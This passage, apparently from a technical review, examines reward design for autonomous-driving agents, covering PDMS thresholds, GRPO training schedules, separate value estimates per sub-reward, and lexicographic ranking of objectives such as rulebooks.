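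Training on PDMS alone raised the planner's score from 88.50 to 90.19. With the bonus, the score reached 90.25 with a threshold of 0, 90.21 at 0.3, 90.22 at 0.6 and 90.36 at 0.9. Sheng and colleagues explain that about 99% of the sampled trajectories already scored above 0.6, so the lower thresholds excluded almost nothing. They suggest 0.9 works better because it separates safe from unsafe novelty.

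The PDMS formula doesn't support that explanation. A trajectory that fails the TTC test scores at most 0.583, one that hits a static object scores at most 0.5, and one that hits another road user or leaves the drivable area scores zero. A threshold of 0.6 therefore already excludes every safety failure. Raising it to 0.9 also excludes uncomfortable trajectories and slow ones. A trajectory with full safety and comfort scores still needs progress above 0.76 to pass, so the "safety threshold" is also a progress threshold. The improvement over PDMS alone is only 0.17 points.

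### Run-then-Walk: why training on PDMS lowered PDMS

For most of these planners, training on PDMS raised PDMS. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk*, found the opposite with AutoDrive-P³. They started from an imitation-trained version that drove safely but slowly and trained it with GRPO for three passes through the training data. Its progress score rose from 81.7 to 88.8, but PDMS fell from 87.8 to 85.7 because the car collided and left the road more often.

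Their explanation is that progress makes up 5/12 of the weights in PDMS and is the easiest part to improve, so the planner first learned to drive further in every scene. It started to improve safety only when progress levelled off, and by then it was searching among aggressive trajectories for the least dangerous ones.

This explains why progress improved first, but not why the total fell, since a collision with another road user reduces a trajectory's score to zero. GRPO's normalisation may be part of the reason. Suppose the planner can't distinguish safe scenes from dangerous ones, and half the trajectories in each group are fast. In a safe scene, the fast ones score 0.958 and the slow ones 0.833. In a dangerous scene, the fast ones crash and score 0, while the slow ones score 0.833. After division by the group's standard deviation, the fast trajectories have an advantage of +1 in every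 safe scene and −1 in every dangerous one, although a crash lowers the score by almost seven times as much as the extra progress raises it. Training then favours the fast trajectories as long as fewer than half the scenes are dangerous, even though driving fast lowers the average score when more than 13% of scenes are dangerous.

Other teams' results only partly fit this explanation. Xu and colleagues subtract the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation, and their planner improved mostly on safety. Its collision score rose from 98.5 to 99.2 and its TTC score from 94.4 to 97.0, while its progress score rose only from 81.8 to 82.3. But Sheng and colleagues do divide by the standard deviation, and their planner improved slightly on both safety and progress. The planners differ in many other ways, so neither result isolates the effect of normalisation.

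Ye and colleagues kept the three epochs of training on PDMS, which they call the Run stage, and added a Walk stage of two epochs with a different reward:

reward = no collision + on drivable area + endpoint score

This reward is zero if the car leaves the drivable area or causes a collision with another road user. The endpoint score measures how close the trajectory ends to where the human driver was after four seconds. It is 1 for distances below 20, presumably in metres, and falls in steps of 0.2 to zero at 60. A human driving at 10 metres per second covers 40 metres in four seconds, so a trajectory could cover little more than half that distance and still score 1.

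The Walk reward therefore scores all safe trajectories almost the same and has no term for progress. The planner probably kept making progress because GRPO's penalty in the Walk stage kept it close to the planner from the end of the Run stage, rather than to the cautious imitation-trained one. Training collapsed when Ye and colleagues removed this penalty.

They also compared other ways of combining the two rewards:

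| Schedule | No collision | On drivable area | TTC | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run only | 94.8 | 95.1 | 84.8 | 88.8 | 85.7 |
| Walk only | 99.1 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 81.5 | 89.7 |
| Both together | 98.0 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
| Walk, then Run | 98.9 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 83.7 | 90.2 |
| Run, then Walk | 98.6 | 97.3 | 95.5 | 88.9 | 91.8 |

The Walk stage restored most of the lost safety without reducing progress. The whole schedule took five epochs, while the planner's original safety-first training took ten.

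The new planner's higher total comes entirely from 5.2 more points of progress. It scores slightly lower than the original on collisions, drivable area and TTC, so the higher total doesn't mean that it is safer. Someone who gives collisions more weight than they have in PDMS could reasonably prefer the original, or the planner trained only on the Walk reward.

The same issue arises in the choice of safety tests. When Ye and colleagues added TTC to the Walk reward, the collision score rose from 98.6 to 98.7 and TTC from 95.5 to 96.0, but progress fell from 88.9 to 86.9 and PDMS from 91.8 to 91.2. They left TTC out because it made the planner too cautious, a judgement that depends on how PDMS weighs progress against safety.

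The comparison with Run only is also somewhat unfair, because its figures match the planner's after three epochs, when safety had only begun to recover, and the full schedule had two more epochs. Longer training on PDMS might have recovered some of the loss. The drop is not inevitable, since training on PDMS raised the total from 88.6 to 91.1 for Sun and colleagues and from 86.7 to 90.3 for Xu and colleagues.

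On ReCogDrive, a second planner, the two-stage schedule moved the trade-off in the other direction: the collision score improved from 98.1 to 98.6, while progress fell from 86.5 to 85.9. PDMS rose only from 90.6 to 91.0. The schedule can evidently raise PDMS on both planners, but it doesn't determine which objective improves.

### When every sample fails the test

GRPO learns nothing from a scene where all the sampled trajectories score the same, and a gate that gives every failure a zero causes this whenever they all fail. If each trajectory has a probability q of passing, the chance that a group of G contains at least one that passes is

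1 − (1 − q)^G

Ye and colleagues use a group size of eight, which makes this 57% if q is 10% but 8% if q is 1%. So the planner gets the least guidance in the scenes where it drives worst.

One remedy is to grade failures. In Sun and colleagues' reward, S still differs between two trajectories that both crash. A car that hits something three seconds into a four-second plan gets more credit for timing than one that hits it after one second, and a car that leaves the road by a few centimetres scores higher than one that leaves it by a metre. These differences give training a direction for improvement, although a later crash is not always milder.

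The correction stage addresses the same problem before reinforcement learning begins. Sun and colleagues ran the imitation-trained planner on the training scenes and collected the cases where it crashed or left the road. For each case, they searched a bank of human trajectories for one similar to the failed plan but safe in that scene, then trained the planner to produce it. Later groups of samples are therefore more likely to contain a safe trajectory.

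In ZTRS, Li and colleagues calculate the EPDMS of every trajectory on a fixed list of 16,384 for each training scene, and use all of these scores in each update instead of sampling. Training therefore has a signal as long as at least one trajectory is safe. Two runs that used the full list scored 85.3 and 85.5, while two that used REINFORCE, an older method that samples from the same list, scored 75.0 and 72.6. The scores can be stored and reused because the list never changes, so the method doesn't transfer directly to planners that generate new trajectories for each scene.

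### Hard thresholds

Many gates depend on a yes-or-no test, so a small change in a trajectory can completely change the reward, as Ma and colleagues point out for the collision and drivable-area factors. A car whose corner crosses the edge of the drivable area by a centimetre scores zero, while one that stays a centimetre inside keeps its full score. PDMS gives no extra reward for leaving more room.

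A larger penalty doesn't necessarily solve this. Ma and colleagues tried subtracting an extra penalty for collisions and leaving the drivable area, on top of the factors already in PDMS. In one experiment they applied it to the part of the planner that corrects positions, and in another to the part that corrects headings. The average number of points lost to these violations rose slightly in both. In the heading experiment, the number of test scenes with an imperfect collision score fell from 204 to 201, but those with a drivable-area violation rose from 497 to 522. These differences are small, and the extra penalty brought no clear benefit.

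Thresholds can also fail in a switched reward. The passenger-directed agent's first rule term used fixed braking distances, and the agent stopped too early when the distance was long. When it was shorter, the agent found ways to avoid the penalty and learned to break the rule. The designers replaced the threshold with an imaginary stationary car that appears at the stop line whenever the light turns yellow or red or a pedestrian is crossing. The agent's ordinary rewards for TTC and headway then apply to the stop line, so the incentive to brake increases gradually as the agent approaches.

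### Gates based on four-second simulations

A gate can respond only to violations that occur within the simulation, so in NAVSIM a trajectory that leads to a collision after five seconds can pass the collision test. The time-to-collision (TTC) term catches some of these cases. The recorded traffic also doesn't react, so a plan can fail because another car drives into space its driver would have left free, or pass because a car behind never has to brake.

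Scoring each plan separately also allows successive plans to conflict. When Li and colleagues trained ZTRS on EPDMS alone, its score for agreement between plans was only 53.8. Subtracting 0.2 from the reward whenever a new plan departed too sharply from the previous one raised that score to 77.2, and EPDMS rose from 84.2 to 85.3. They had to add this term outside the gate because a single four-second plan can't show whether the car will keep changing its plans.

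Good scores in short simulations carry over to longer drives to some extent. Li and colleagues tested ZTRS in HUGSIM without further training. In this simulator, the planner's choices affect what it sees next. ZTRS scored higher than a similar planner trained with human demonstrations, which suggests that it had not merely learned to exploit the four-second test.

Performance can still fall sharply when the car starts from an unfamiliar position. Ye and colleagues also tested AutoDrive-P³ on Navhard, a set of difficult scenes with a follow-up stage in which the planner starts from altered positions and receives synthetic images. From the original scenes to the follow-up stage, its collision score fell from 97.1 to 81.6 and its drivable-area score fell from 86.9 to 72.1. Some of that drop may come from the synthetic images.

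## Learning a separate value estimate for each sub-reward

A weighted sum or a gate combines the sub-rewards into a single number before the agent learns from them. The agent then learns one value estimate per action, and a low value could mean either a long delay or a likely crash. Designers can instead train a separate value estimate for each sub-reward and combine the estimates only when the agent chooses an action.

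### One network with several heads

The usual design is a neural network whose first layers, shared by all the sub-rewards, turn the situation into a set of features. Each sub-reward then has its own output layer, called a head. An ordinary Q-network for Xie and Liu's junction has nine outputs, one for each acceleration. A network with one head for speed and another for distance would have eighteen.

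MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, show how to convert a broad class of existing algorithms to this design. A training step goes as follows:

1. The agent acts and receives the reward vector.
2. Each head gets its own target, which is its sub-reward plus the discounted value that the same head gives to the next action: target = rᵢ + γ × Qᵢ(next situation, next action).
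3. Training moves each head's estimate towards its target and adjusts the shared layers at the same time.
4. To compare actions, the agent multiplies each head's value by that sub-reward's weight and adds the results.

An agent without a separate policy network takes the action with the highest total. Algorithms such as SAC instead use the total to train the policy network, and the network that estimates values is called the critic. Some designers give each sub-reward its own critic instead of its own head.

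The values can be added because the total reward is the sum of the sub-rewards. If a drive earns 8 points for progress and loses 3 for safety, its return is 5. Averages over many drives add up in the same way, as long as they cover the same drives. If the progress average came from bold drives and the safety average from cautious ones, their sum would be a score that no policy achieves. All the heads therefore have to evaluate the same policy.

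### When the heads evaluate different policies

Ordinary Q-learning uses the best next action in its target. If each head applies this rule separately, the heads may assume different next actions, because the best action for progress may differ from the best one for safety. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, identified this fault. They built an agent from simpler subagents, each with its own reward and learning process. A central arbitrator adds up the subagents' Q-values and picks the action with the highest sum.

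Suppose a car at a junction can go now, through a reasonable gap, or wait. If it waits, the next gap will be tight, and the car can either take it or stay where it is. With equal weights and no discounting, the outcomes are:

| Action now | Next action | Progress | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | None needed | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Wait | Take the tight gap | 5 | −12 | −7 |
| Wait | Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

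The car should go now. But when each head uses its own best next action, the progress head values waiting at 5, based on then taking the tight gap, and the safety head values it at 0, based on staying put. The sum is 5, more than the 4 for going, so the car waits. It never earns those 5 points because it can't both take the gap and stay put.

Apart from learning errors, a head trained this way can overestimate how much of its sub-reward the agent will earn but never underestimate it, because a policy that maximises only that sub-reward earns at least as much of it as any other policy. The total estimate is therefore too high wherever the sub-rewards favour different next actions, which is where the agent has to make a trade-off.

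Russell and Zimdars fix this by training every head with Sarsa, an algorithm whose target uses the next action the agent actually takes. The car in the example stays put after waiting, so the progress head learns that waiting earns 0. The total value of waiting is then 0, and the car goes. With this change, the combined agent reaches the best policy for the summed reward.

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, get the same result with a rule closer to Q-learning. They find the next action with the highest weighted total and use that one action in every head's target. The weighted sum of the targets is then

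total reward + γ × highest total value in the next situation

which is the ordinary Q-learning target. Their proof holds only if every head receives a full description of the situation.

Laroche and colleagues call a head "egocentric" if it computes its values using its own best next action, and show that such heads can stop an agent from doing anything. Suppose there are two goals worth 1 point each, reaching either one ends the episode, and the agent can also stay put. Each head's value for staying put includes reaching its own goal one step later, so the total is 2γ, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, staying put has a value of 1.98 and moving to either goal has a value of 1, so the agent stays put forever. Random exploration doesn't solve this, because the problem is wrong values rather than a tie between options.

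The test used a simplified Pac-Man game, where the agent collects fruit in a maze and avoids two ghosts. With egocentric heads and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent went to the centre of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With a factor of 0.4, it played almost perfectly. Heads that shared the next action did nearly as well at 0.9. When the rewards were noisy, they outperformed the egocentric heads at 0.4, even if the noise in their own rewards had 100 times the variance.

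A driving agent can't use a discount factor that low, because at four decisions per second, a collision two seconds ahead would count for less than 0.1% of its penalty. The agent has to give weight to distant rewards, so the choice of next action in the targets also matters.

### The Hybrid Reward Architecture

Van Seijen and colleagues introduced the Hybrid Reward Architecture in 2017 and used it to beat Ms. Pac-Man, one of the hardest Atari games, by dividing the game into hundreds of subtasks. Dividing a task can make learning much easier because each head may need only a small part of the situation. The simplified game of Laroche and colleagues has about 10²⁸ possible states, but the head for one fruit needs only the agent's position, out of 76, and whether the fruit is still there, which makes 152 states.

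This saving has a drawback, because a head whose input covers only one fruit can't predict which way the whole agent will turn next. According to Laroche and colleagues, who all also worked on the Hybrid Reward Architecture, each head in its Ms. Pac-Man version instead estimates value as if future actions were random. Because every head makes the same assumption, their values can be added, but they overstate the danger. For example, the agent would avoid crossing a bridge because random steps might take it over the edge. A car that evaluated its options this way would avoid almost any road with oncoming traffic.

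MacGlashan and colleagues instead describe each of the architecture's heads as optimal only for its own sub-reward. Under either description, the heads don't estimate the value of the policy the agent follows, so the action with the highest total may not be the best one.

Yuan and colleagues applied the multi-head design to a highway driving agent in 2019. A driving agent has far fewer sub-rewards than Ms. Pac-Man has subtasks, so its heads can share one network and all receive the full situation as input, as the proof by Laroche and colleagues requires.

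### Whether separate estimates improve learning

If every head estimates values for the agent's own policy and training is perfect, the weighted sum of their outputs equals the value that a single-output network would learn, so the best policy is also the same. Separate heads can improve driving only by making the values easier to learn. They can also make learning harder, because the network has more to predict.

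MacGlashan and colleagues compared SAC with and without separate heads on eight simulated control tasks, none of them driving. Their simplest multi-head version did significantly worse than ordinary SAC. Part of the problem was a safeguard in SAC, which trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating value. If one network predicts 10 for progress and −4 for safety, and the other predicts 8 and −1, their totals are 6 and 7, and the lower total is 6. Taking the minimum for each head separately gives 8 and −4, a total of 4, which is lower than either network's total.

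They fixed this by using all the heads of whichever network has the lower total. They also adjusted each training step so that improving one head does less harm to the others. With both changes, the multi-head agent slightly outperformed ordinary SAC overall, but its results varied more. They claim that separate heads are useful mainly for understanding the agent rather than improving its performance.

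### Learning collision value on its own

Separate estimates are most attractive when one sub-reward is rare and very large. *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Cai and Hsu, 2021) presents a later version of LeTS-Drive, the planner for driving through crowds. It keeps the earlier version's collision penalty, which is 36,500 points at the top speed of 6 metres per second. The penalty for standing still is 4 points per step. Because the planner makes three decisions per second, the penalty for one top-speed collision equals the penalty for standing still for about 51 minutes, before discounting.

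A small change in the position of a nearby motorcycle can therefore change the total value by thousands of points. Such jumps are hard for a neural network to learn. A 1% error in the value of a full-speed collision is 365 points, far more than the difference in value between a smooth drive and a jerky one.

Cai and Hsu's network learns one value for collisions and another for speed, braking and lane changes. The planner searches a tree of possible futures, chooses the action with the best total, and records both values for that action. This avoids the fault that Russell and Zimdars identified. Each value is often exactly zero, so the network first predicts whether it is zero and, if it isn't, predicts its size.

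In tests with new crowds at the junction where it had trained, one version of the planner had near-misses in 0.57% of time steps, compared with 1.00% for a planner that searched without learned estimates. It also drove more slowly, at 2.74 metres per second compared with 3.53. Cai and Hsu didn't test the planner with a single combined value estimate, so these results don't show how much separating the estimates helped.

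Unlike smoothing the reward, splitting the value makes learning easier without changing the trade-off between collisions and delay. In another version, Cai and Hsu trained the policy network with SAC and found the original collision penalty too large and too rare to use directly. They replaced it with a penalty of 1 / (9 × TTC²), where TTC is the time to collision in seconds, and gave the agent up to 0.05 points per step for speed. At their near-miss threshold, a TTC of 0.33 seconds, the penalty is about 1 point, which equals the speed reward for 20 steps at full speed. The original trade-off was very different, with a full-speed collision penalized as much as 9,125 steps at a standstill.

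The policy trained on this smoother reward drove too aggressively without the planner's search. Cai and Hsu attribute this mainly to its training experience, which came largely from the planner and included the benefits of driving fast. The new trade-off between reward terms may also have contributed.

### A highway agent with separate safety critics

*Hybrid Action Based Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective Compatible Autonomous Driving* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to drive on a simulated three-lane highway. At each step, the agent chooses whether to keep its lane or move left or right, and sets the length of the manoeuvre and an acceleration. Six critics estimate the value of the safety reward, which covers collisions, leaving the road and time to collision. Another six estimate the value of the general performance reward, which covers speed, comfort and how much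 other cars have to change speed. The agent averages the estimates in each group, then adds the two averages with weights of 0.4 for safety and 0.6 for general performance.

The agent also uses the six critics in each group to guide exploration during training. It more often tries actions for which their value estimates differ widely, because it has probably not learned enough about those actions.

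The critics' targets combine separate and shared next actions. Each critic learns from one target that uses the best next lane choice for its own objective and from a similar target for its group's average, which together have a weight of 0.7 in the training loss. A target that uses the best lane choice for the weighted total has a weight of 0.2, and the remaining 0.1 keeps the critics in a group close together. If staying behind a lorry is safest and overtaking is fastest, the safety critics' own targets are calculated as if the car stays behind, and the general critics' own targets as if it overtakes. This fault is milder than in the junction example because all the critics use the same acceleration and manoeuvre length, and the shared target pulls the total towards a consistent value.

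Jin and colleagues tested the separation by comparing an agent that had one critic for the whole reward with an agent that had two, one for safety and one for general performance. Neither agent used the groups of six. They tested both agents in simulated traffic and on HighD, a dataset of real highway traffic in which the other cars repeat their recorded movements.

| Traffic | Critics | Average speed | Collision rate | Variance of acceleration | Variance of steering |
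|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | One | 10.36 m/s | 0.08% | 0.175 | 0.0016 |
| Simulated | Two | 10.63 m/s | 0.03% | 0.160 | 0.0020 |
| Recorded | One | 13.49 m/s | 0.04% | 0.073 | 0.0024 |
| Recorded | Two | 14.71 m/s | 0.01% | 0.057 | 0.0019 |

The agent with two critics was faster and safer in each setting. It did worse only in simulated traffic, where its steering was less steady. Since both agents used the same reward weights, the improvement seems to come from better learning rather than a different trade-off between speed and safety.

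However, the collision rates are hard to interpret. Each test had 200 episodes, so a single crash would be 0.5% of episodes. The percentages must refer to something else, perhaps time steps, but Jin and colleagues don't define them. It is therefore unclear how many crashes the difference between 0.03% and 0.08% represents.

The full agent, with six critics per group, reached 10.87 metres per second in simulated traffic with a collision rate of 0.04%. It drove slightly faster than the agent with two critics but had slightly more collisions. It also learned faster, converging after about 1,400 episodes instead of 1,700.

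### Showing which sub-reward drove a choice

Separate values also let a designer see why an agent preferred one action to another. In the junction example, going earns 6 more points for progress than waiting and loses 2 more for safety, so the agent goes because the gain in progress is larger. Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed this kind of explanation in 2019 for agents that choose from a fixed list of actions. The household robot of Hayes and colleagues would need the same information to tell its owner about the dog.

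Steering and acceleration can vary continuously, so there may be no obvious second action to compare. MacGlashan and colleagues instead measure each sub-reward's influence. They calculate the direction in which a small change to the action would raise the total value most, then repeat the calculation without one sub-reward. The more the result changes, the more that sub-reward influences the action. A sub-reward can have a very high estimated value but almost no influence if that value is about the same for every action.

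In one test by MacGlashan and colleagues, a simulated two-legged robot walked over obstacles. The reward for moving forward had more influence than the penalty for falling, except when the robot was about to fall into a pit or reached an obstacle it couldn't pass. At that obstacle, it stood still to avoid falling. The researchers suggest that the robot may need more exploration to find a way past, whereas a designer who saw only the robot standing still might have raised the reward for moving forward.

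Influence also helped them with a problem that affects driving agents. Early in training, the penalty for falling had so much influence that the robot often didn't try to walk, much as a driving agent that drives poorly can learn to stay parked. They raised the weight on falling gradually from 0.01 to 1, and the robot walked further early in training. This gives limited support to Knox and colleagues' untested suggestion of raising the collision weight as an agent improves. Agents with a constant weight also learned good policies eventually, and walking alone is much simpler than driving in traffic.

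Separate heads can also reveal when the agent's input lacks information. In a simulated spacecraft landing, the prediction for the landing reward stayed flat after touchdown, even as the reward approached. The simulator waits many steps before giving this reward, and the agent's input didn't change during the wait. When MacGlashan and colleagues gave the agent the time since the craft had stopped moving, the predictions improved markedly. A single value estimate would have mixed this error with the errors for eight other sub-rewards.

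### What an explanation does not prove

An explanation based on heads gives the network's estimates, which may be wrong. In the landing task, the head for crashes sometimes predicted a positive value, although the crash sub-reward can only be zero or negative. A driving agent might similarly estimate a safety loss of 2 for going when a cyclist makes the real loss 20. The explanation would correctly describe why the agent went, but it would not be evidence that going was safe. It also would not show whether the network had missed the cyclist or misjudged the cyclist's speed.

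Egocentric heads can also give a misleading explanation even if each one has learned its own value perfectly. In the junction example, they would show waiting as earning 5 for progress with no safety penalty, a result that no sequence of actions produces.

The estimates apply only to the agent's current policy. A designer can multiply the safety values by a larger weight and see which immediate choices would change, but retraining with that weight also changes the agent's later actions and therefore the values. MacGlashan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. The effect may be large in driving, because Zhu and Zhao (2021) found in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* that adjusting a design's parameters can produce a substantially different policy.

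Planners trained with GRPO lack the Q-values that such explanations need. A designer can still compare the sub-scores of two trajectories in the simulation, but those scores show what training rewarded, not what the planner predicted when it chose between them.

### The weights still decide

In the junction example, going has values of 6 for progress and −2 for safety, while waiting has 0 for both. With a safety weight of 1, the car goes. With a weight of 4, the total for going is 6 − 8 = −2, so the car waits. The heads give the same four values in both cases, and those values don't determine which weight is right.

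The designers of Jin and colleagues' agent also chose the trade-off between collisions and braking, and separate critics only help the agent learn to act on it. With the agent's weights of 0.4 and 0.6, a collision subtracts 4 points from the reward, and braking at full strength subtracts 0.3 points per step. One collision therefore carries the same penalty as about 13 steps of full braking, before discounting and leaving aside the rewards lost when the episode ends.

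With separate value estimates, designers can combine them in other ways, such as rejecting every action whose collision value is too low and then comparing the rest on progress. Having more estimates doesn't guarantee a better rule for combining them, and in a 2026 experiment, averaging the estimates did worse than training on a single weighted reward.

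## Ranking objectives instead of weighting them

An agent can rank its objectives instead of adding up their value estimates. It compares actions on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. This is called a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. Suppose again that going now means a collision risk of 1 in 1,000 and a delay of one second, while waiting means a risk of 1 in 10,000 and a delay of four seconds. If safety ranks first, the car waits, however long the delay.

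The same idea applies to whole policies. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) define the best policy as one that maximises the first return and, among all the policies that do so, maximises the second, and so on. The designer has to say which objective matters more, but not by how much. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) consider this easier than choosing weights, because weights depend heavily on the scenario, are easily misinterpreted and often require normalisation.

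### Why one reward can't express a strict ranking

Any reward function that scores arriving above staying parked and staying parked above crashing has an indifference point, a crash probability at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) traces this property to the continuity axiom, one of the four assumptions behind expected utility theory. The axiom requires that, for any three ranked outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences can satisfy the other three assumptions without continuity and still be consistent, but that representing them takes a list of numbers compared in lexicographic order, where each number matters only if all earlier ones are tied.

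Shakerinava and colleagues apply this result to an outcome so bad that any chance of it outweighs any benefit. The agent then compares options first by the probability of avoiding that outcome, and by expected reward only if those probabilities are equal. If the outcome is a crash, driving is worthwhile only if it is exactly as safe as staying parked. They concede that lexicographic objectives are appropriate only where objectives can't be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

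A single number is enough if each objective has only a few levels. Halder and colleagues give the example of a car passing a broken-down vehicle. Collision has two levels (0 or 1), lack of progress has seven (0 to 6) and straying from the lane has four (0 to 3). Their planner minimises

cost = 32 × collision + 4 × lack of progress + lane violation

The largest penalty for a lane violation is 3 points, less than one level of progress, and the largest total penalty without a collision is 27 points, less than the penalty for one collision. This weighted sum therefore reproduces the ranking exactly if the planner can predict the outcome of each path with certainty. When outcomes are uncertain, the objectives trade off against each other again, as with PDMS. For example, a 12.5% risk of collision carries an average penalty of 4 points, the same as one level of progress.

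### A tolerance for near ties

When values are continuous, actions almost never tie exactly, so lower-ranked objectives would hardly ever affect the choice. Halder and colleagues point out that a cost of 3.005 on the first objective beats 3.006, even if the costs on the second are 100 and 2. A common remedy is to treat actions as tied if their values are within a set tolerance.

Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a driving agent this way. It chooses among nine actions (seven levels of acceleration or braking and two lane changes) and filters them through four objectives in order:

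1. A fixed rule removes impossible lane changes, such as moving left when there is no left lane.
2. A learned safety estimate removes actions that are too dangerous. The agent loses 1 point for a collision, and also when the time-to-collision (TTC) with any car is below 3 seconds and still falling.
3. A learned estimate for traffic rules removes actions that fail to yield or that keep the car in the wrong lane for its turn.
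4. A fixed rule for speed and comfort prefers to accelerate up to the speed limit, but avoids extreme actions and unnecessary lane changes.

At the second and third steps, the agent keeps an action if its value is at most 0.2 below that of the best remaining action. This tolerance is generous for safety, because a difference of 0.2 corresponds to a collision risk 20 percentage points higher, leaving aside discounting and the TTC penalty. Li and Czarnecki used 0.2 in training and then adjusted the safety tolerance by hand before testing.

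They trained the agents at a junction between a major and a minor road in SUMO, a traffic simulator, and tested each on 1,000 random episodes:

| Agent | Collided | Failed to yield | Wrong lane for turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Ranked objectives | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Ranked, with a safety estimate for each nearby car | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

The comparison favours the ranked agents for reasons unrelated to ranking. They received two of the four objectives as ready-made rules, while the weighted agent had to learn all four from its reward. Li and Czarnecki tried other weights without significant improvement, but acknowledge that a good set may exist. The last two agents use the same ranking, yet one crashed three times as often as the other, so the results depend heavily on how easily the network can learn about danger.

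Other designs set the tolerance differently. Gábor and colleagues (1998) treat every action above a fixed value as good enough. Li and Czarnecki rejected this method partly because learned values are too inaccurate for a fixed cut-off. The agent in *Navigation In Urban Environments Amongst Pedestrians Using Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) keeps actions whose safety value is at least a fixed percentage of the highest safety value. This works only if the highest value is positive. If it is −10 and the percentage is 90%, the cut-off is −9, and even the safest action is rejected.

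### Rulebooks

A designer may not want to rank every pair of objectives. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a more flexible system used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car developer. Each rule measures how badly a drive violates it, with zero meaning full compliance. A speed rule might count the seconds above the limit, and a rule against harming people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. The car can then limit the damage even when it has to break a rule.

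A rulebook ranks these rules by priority in a graph. The ranking is a partial order, so some pairs of rules may have no order between them. One drive is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule.

Suppose an obstacle partly blocks the lane. The car can stop behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane boundary to leave more room. The top rule is not to get stuck. Below it are two rules, keeping clear of obstacles and staying in lane, with no order between them. The last rule is to take the shortest path. Stopping ranks below both other options because it breaks the top rule, but squeezing past and crossing the boundary are incomparable because each does better on one of the middle rules. If the designer then ranks clearance above lane keeping, the car crosses the boundary, and with the reverse ranking it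 squeezes past. Censi and colleagues confirmed both results with their planner.

The choice of ranking can determine which vehicle a car hits. In another test, two vehicles suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, and the car couldn't stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where the car had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault took priority, the planner kept the car in its lane, even though the impact there would be faster. With a strict ranking, it would make the same choice however much faster that impact was.

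Rulebooks can still involve weights. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in use and estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups, or an average of 17 per group. Conflicts between rules of equal rank still have to be settled, and a weighted sum is one permitted method. In one test, the choice of weight changed the planned path. The order of the rules is also open to dispute. Censi and colleagues consider only the placement of human safety at the top to be beyond discussion, and later researchers used crowd judgements to help order the rules.

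### Breaking a rule to obey a higher one

Traffic law itself ranks some rules above others. German drivers may not normally cross a solid line, but they may when something blocks their lane. Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, trained an agent to handle this case in CARLA. They created 1,000 scenarios, each with an 80-metre route and an object blocking the lane.

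The agent normally loses points for every metre outside its lane or off the road. As it approaches an obstacle, the simulator reduces both of these penalties to a tenth, but not the collision penalty. The reward is still a weighted sum, so this changes the relative weights of the rules instead of enforcing a ranking.

The lower penalty may not have been necessary to make passing worthwhile. The agent earns 60 points for reaching the end of the route in the correct lane. If the lane penalty is 1 point per metre, driving 20 metres in the opposite lane loses the agent 20 points at the normal rate and 2 at the reduced rate, both well below 60. This fits the results, in which an agent that planned short trajectories, instead of controlling steering and acceleration directly, did much better than the baseline even with the normal penalties. Reducing the penalties improved that agent further but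 had no clear effect on an agent with direct control.

Even the best agent didn't complete every scenario, mostly because it returned to its lane too early. It also relied on the simulator to signal when an exception to the rules applied. A real car would have to detect that itself, and a mistake would relax the rules at the wrong moment.

### Comparing distributions of returns

Bogdoll and colleagues used the ranking to adjust a single reward. The agent in Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, which shares only its short title with the work on the continuity axiom, instead applies the ranking to separate value estimates. Its objectives, from highest to lowest, are safety (collisions and leaving the road), risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. The agent chooses an action, which is a target speed and a position in the lane, as follows:

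1. A network with one head per objective predicts a distribution of returns for every action. It expresses this as quantiles. The 10% quantile, for example, is the return that one drive in ten falls below.
2. The agent rescales the predictions for each objective so that their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1.
3. It constructs an ideal distribution by taking the highest return that any action offers at each quantile.
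4. It calculates each action's gap, which is its average distance from the ideal.
5. It treats two actions as equal if their gaps differ by no more than a tolerance. Otherwise the action with the smaller gap wins.
6. It works down the ranking and removes the losing actions at each level. A lower objective can't reverse a decision made higher up.
7. It picks at random among the actions left at the end.

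Suppose a car at a junction can go, creep forward or wait, and the safety head predicts three quantiles for each action:

| Action | Bad outcome | Middle outcome | Good outcome | Gap | Gap after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | −9 | −3 | 0 | 3.33 | 1.26 |
| Creep | −3 | −1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Wait | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Ideal | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

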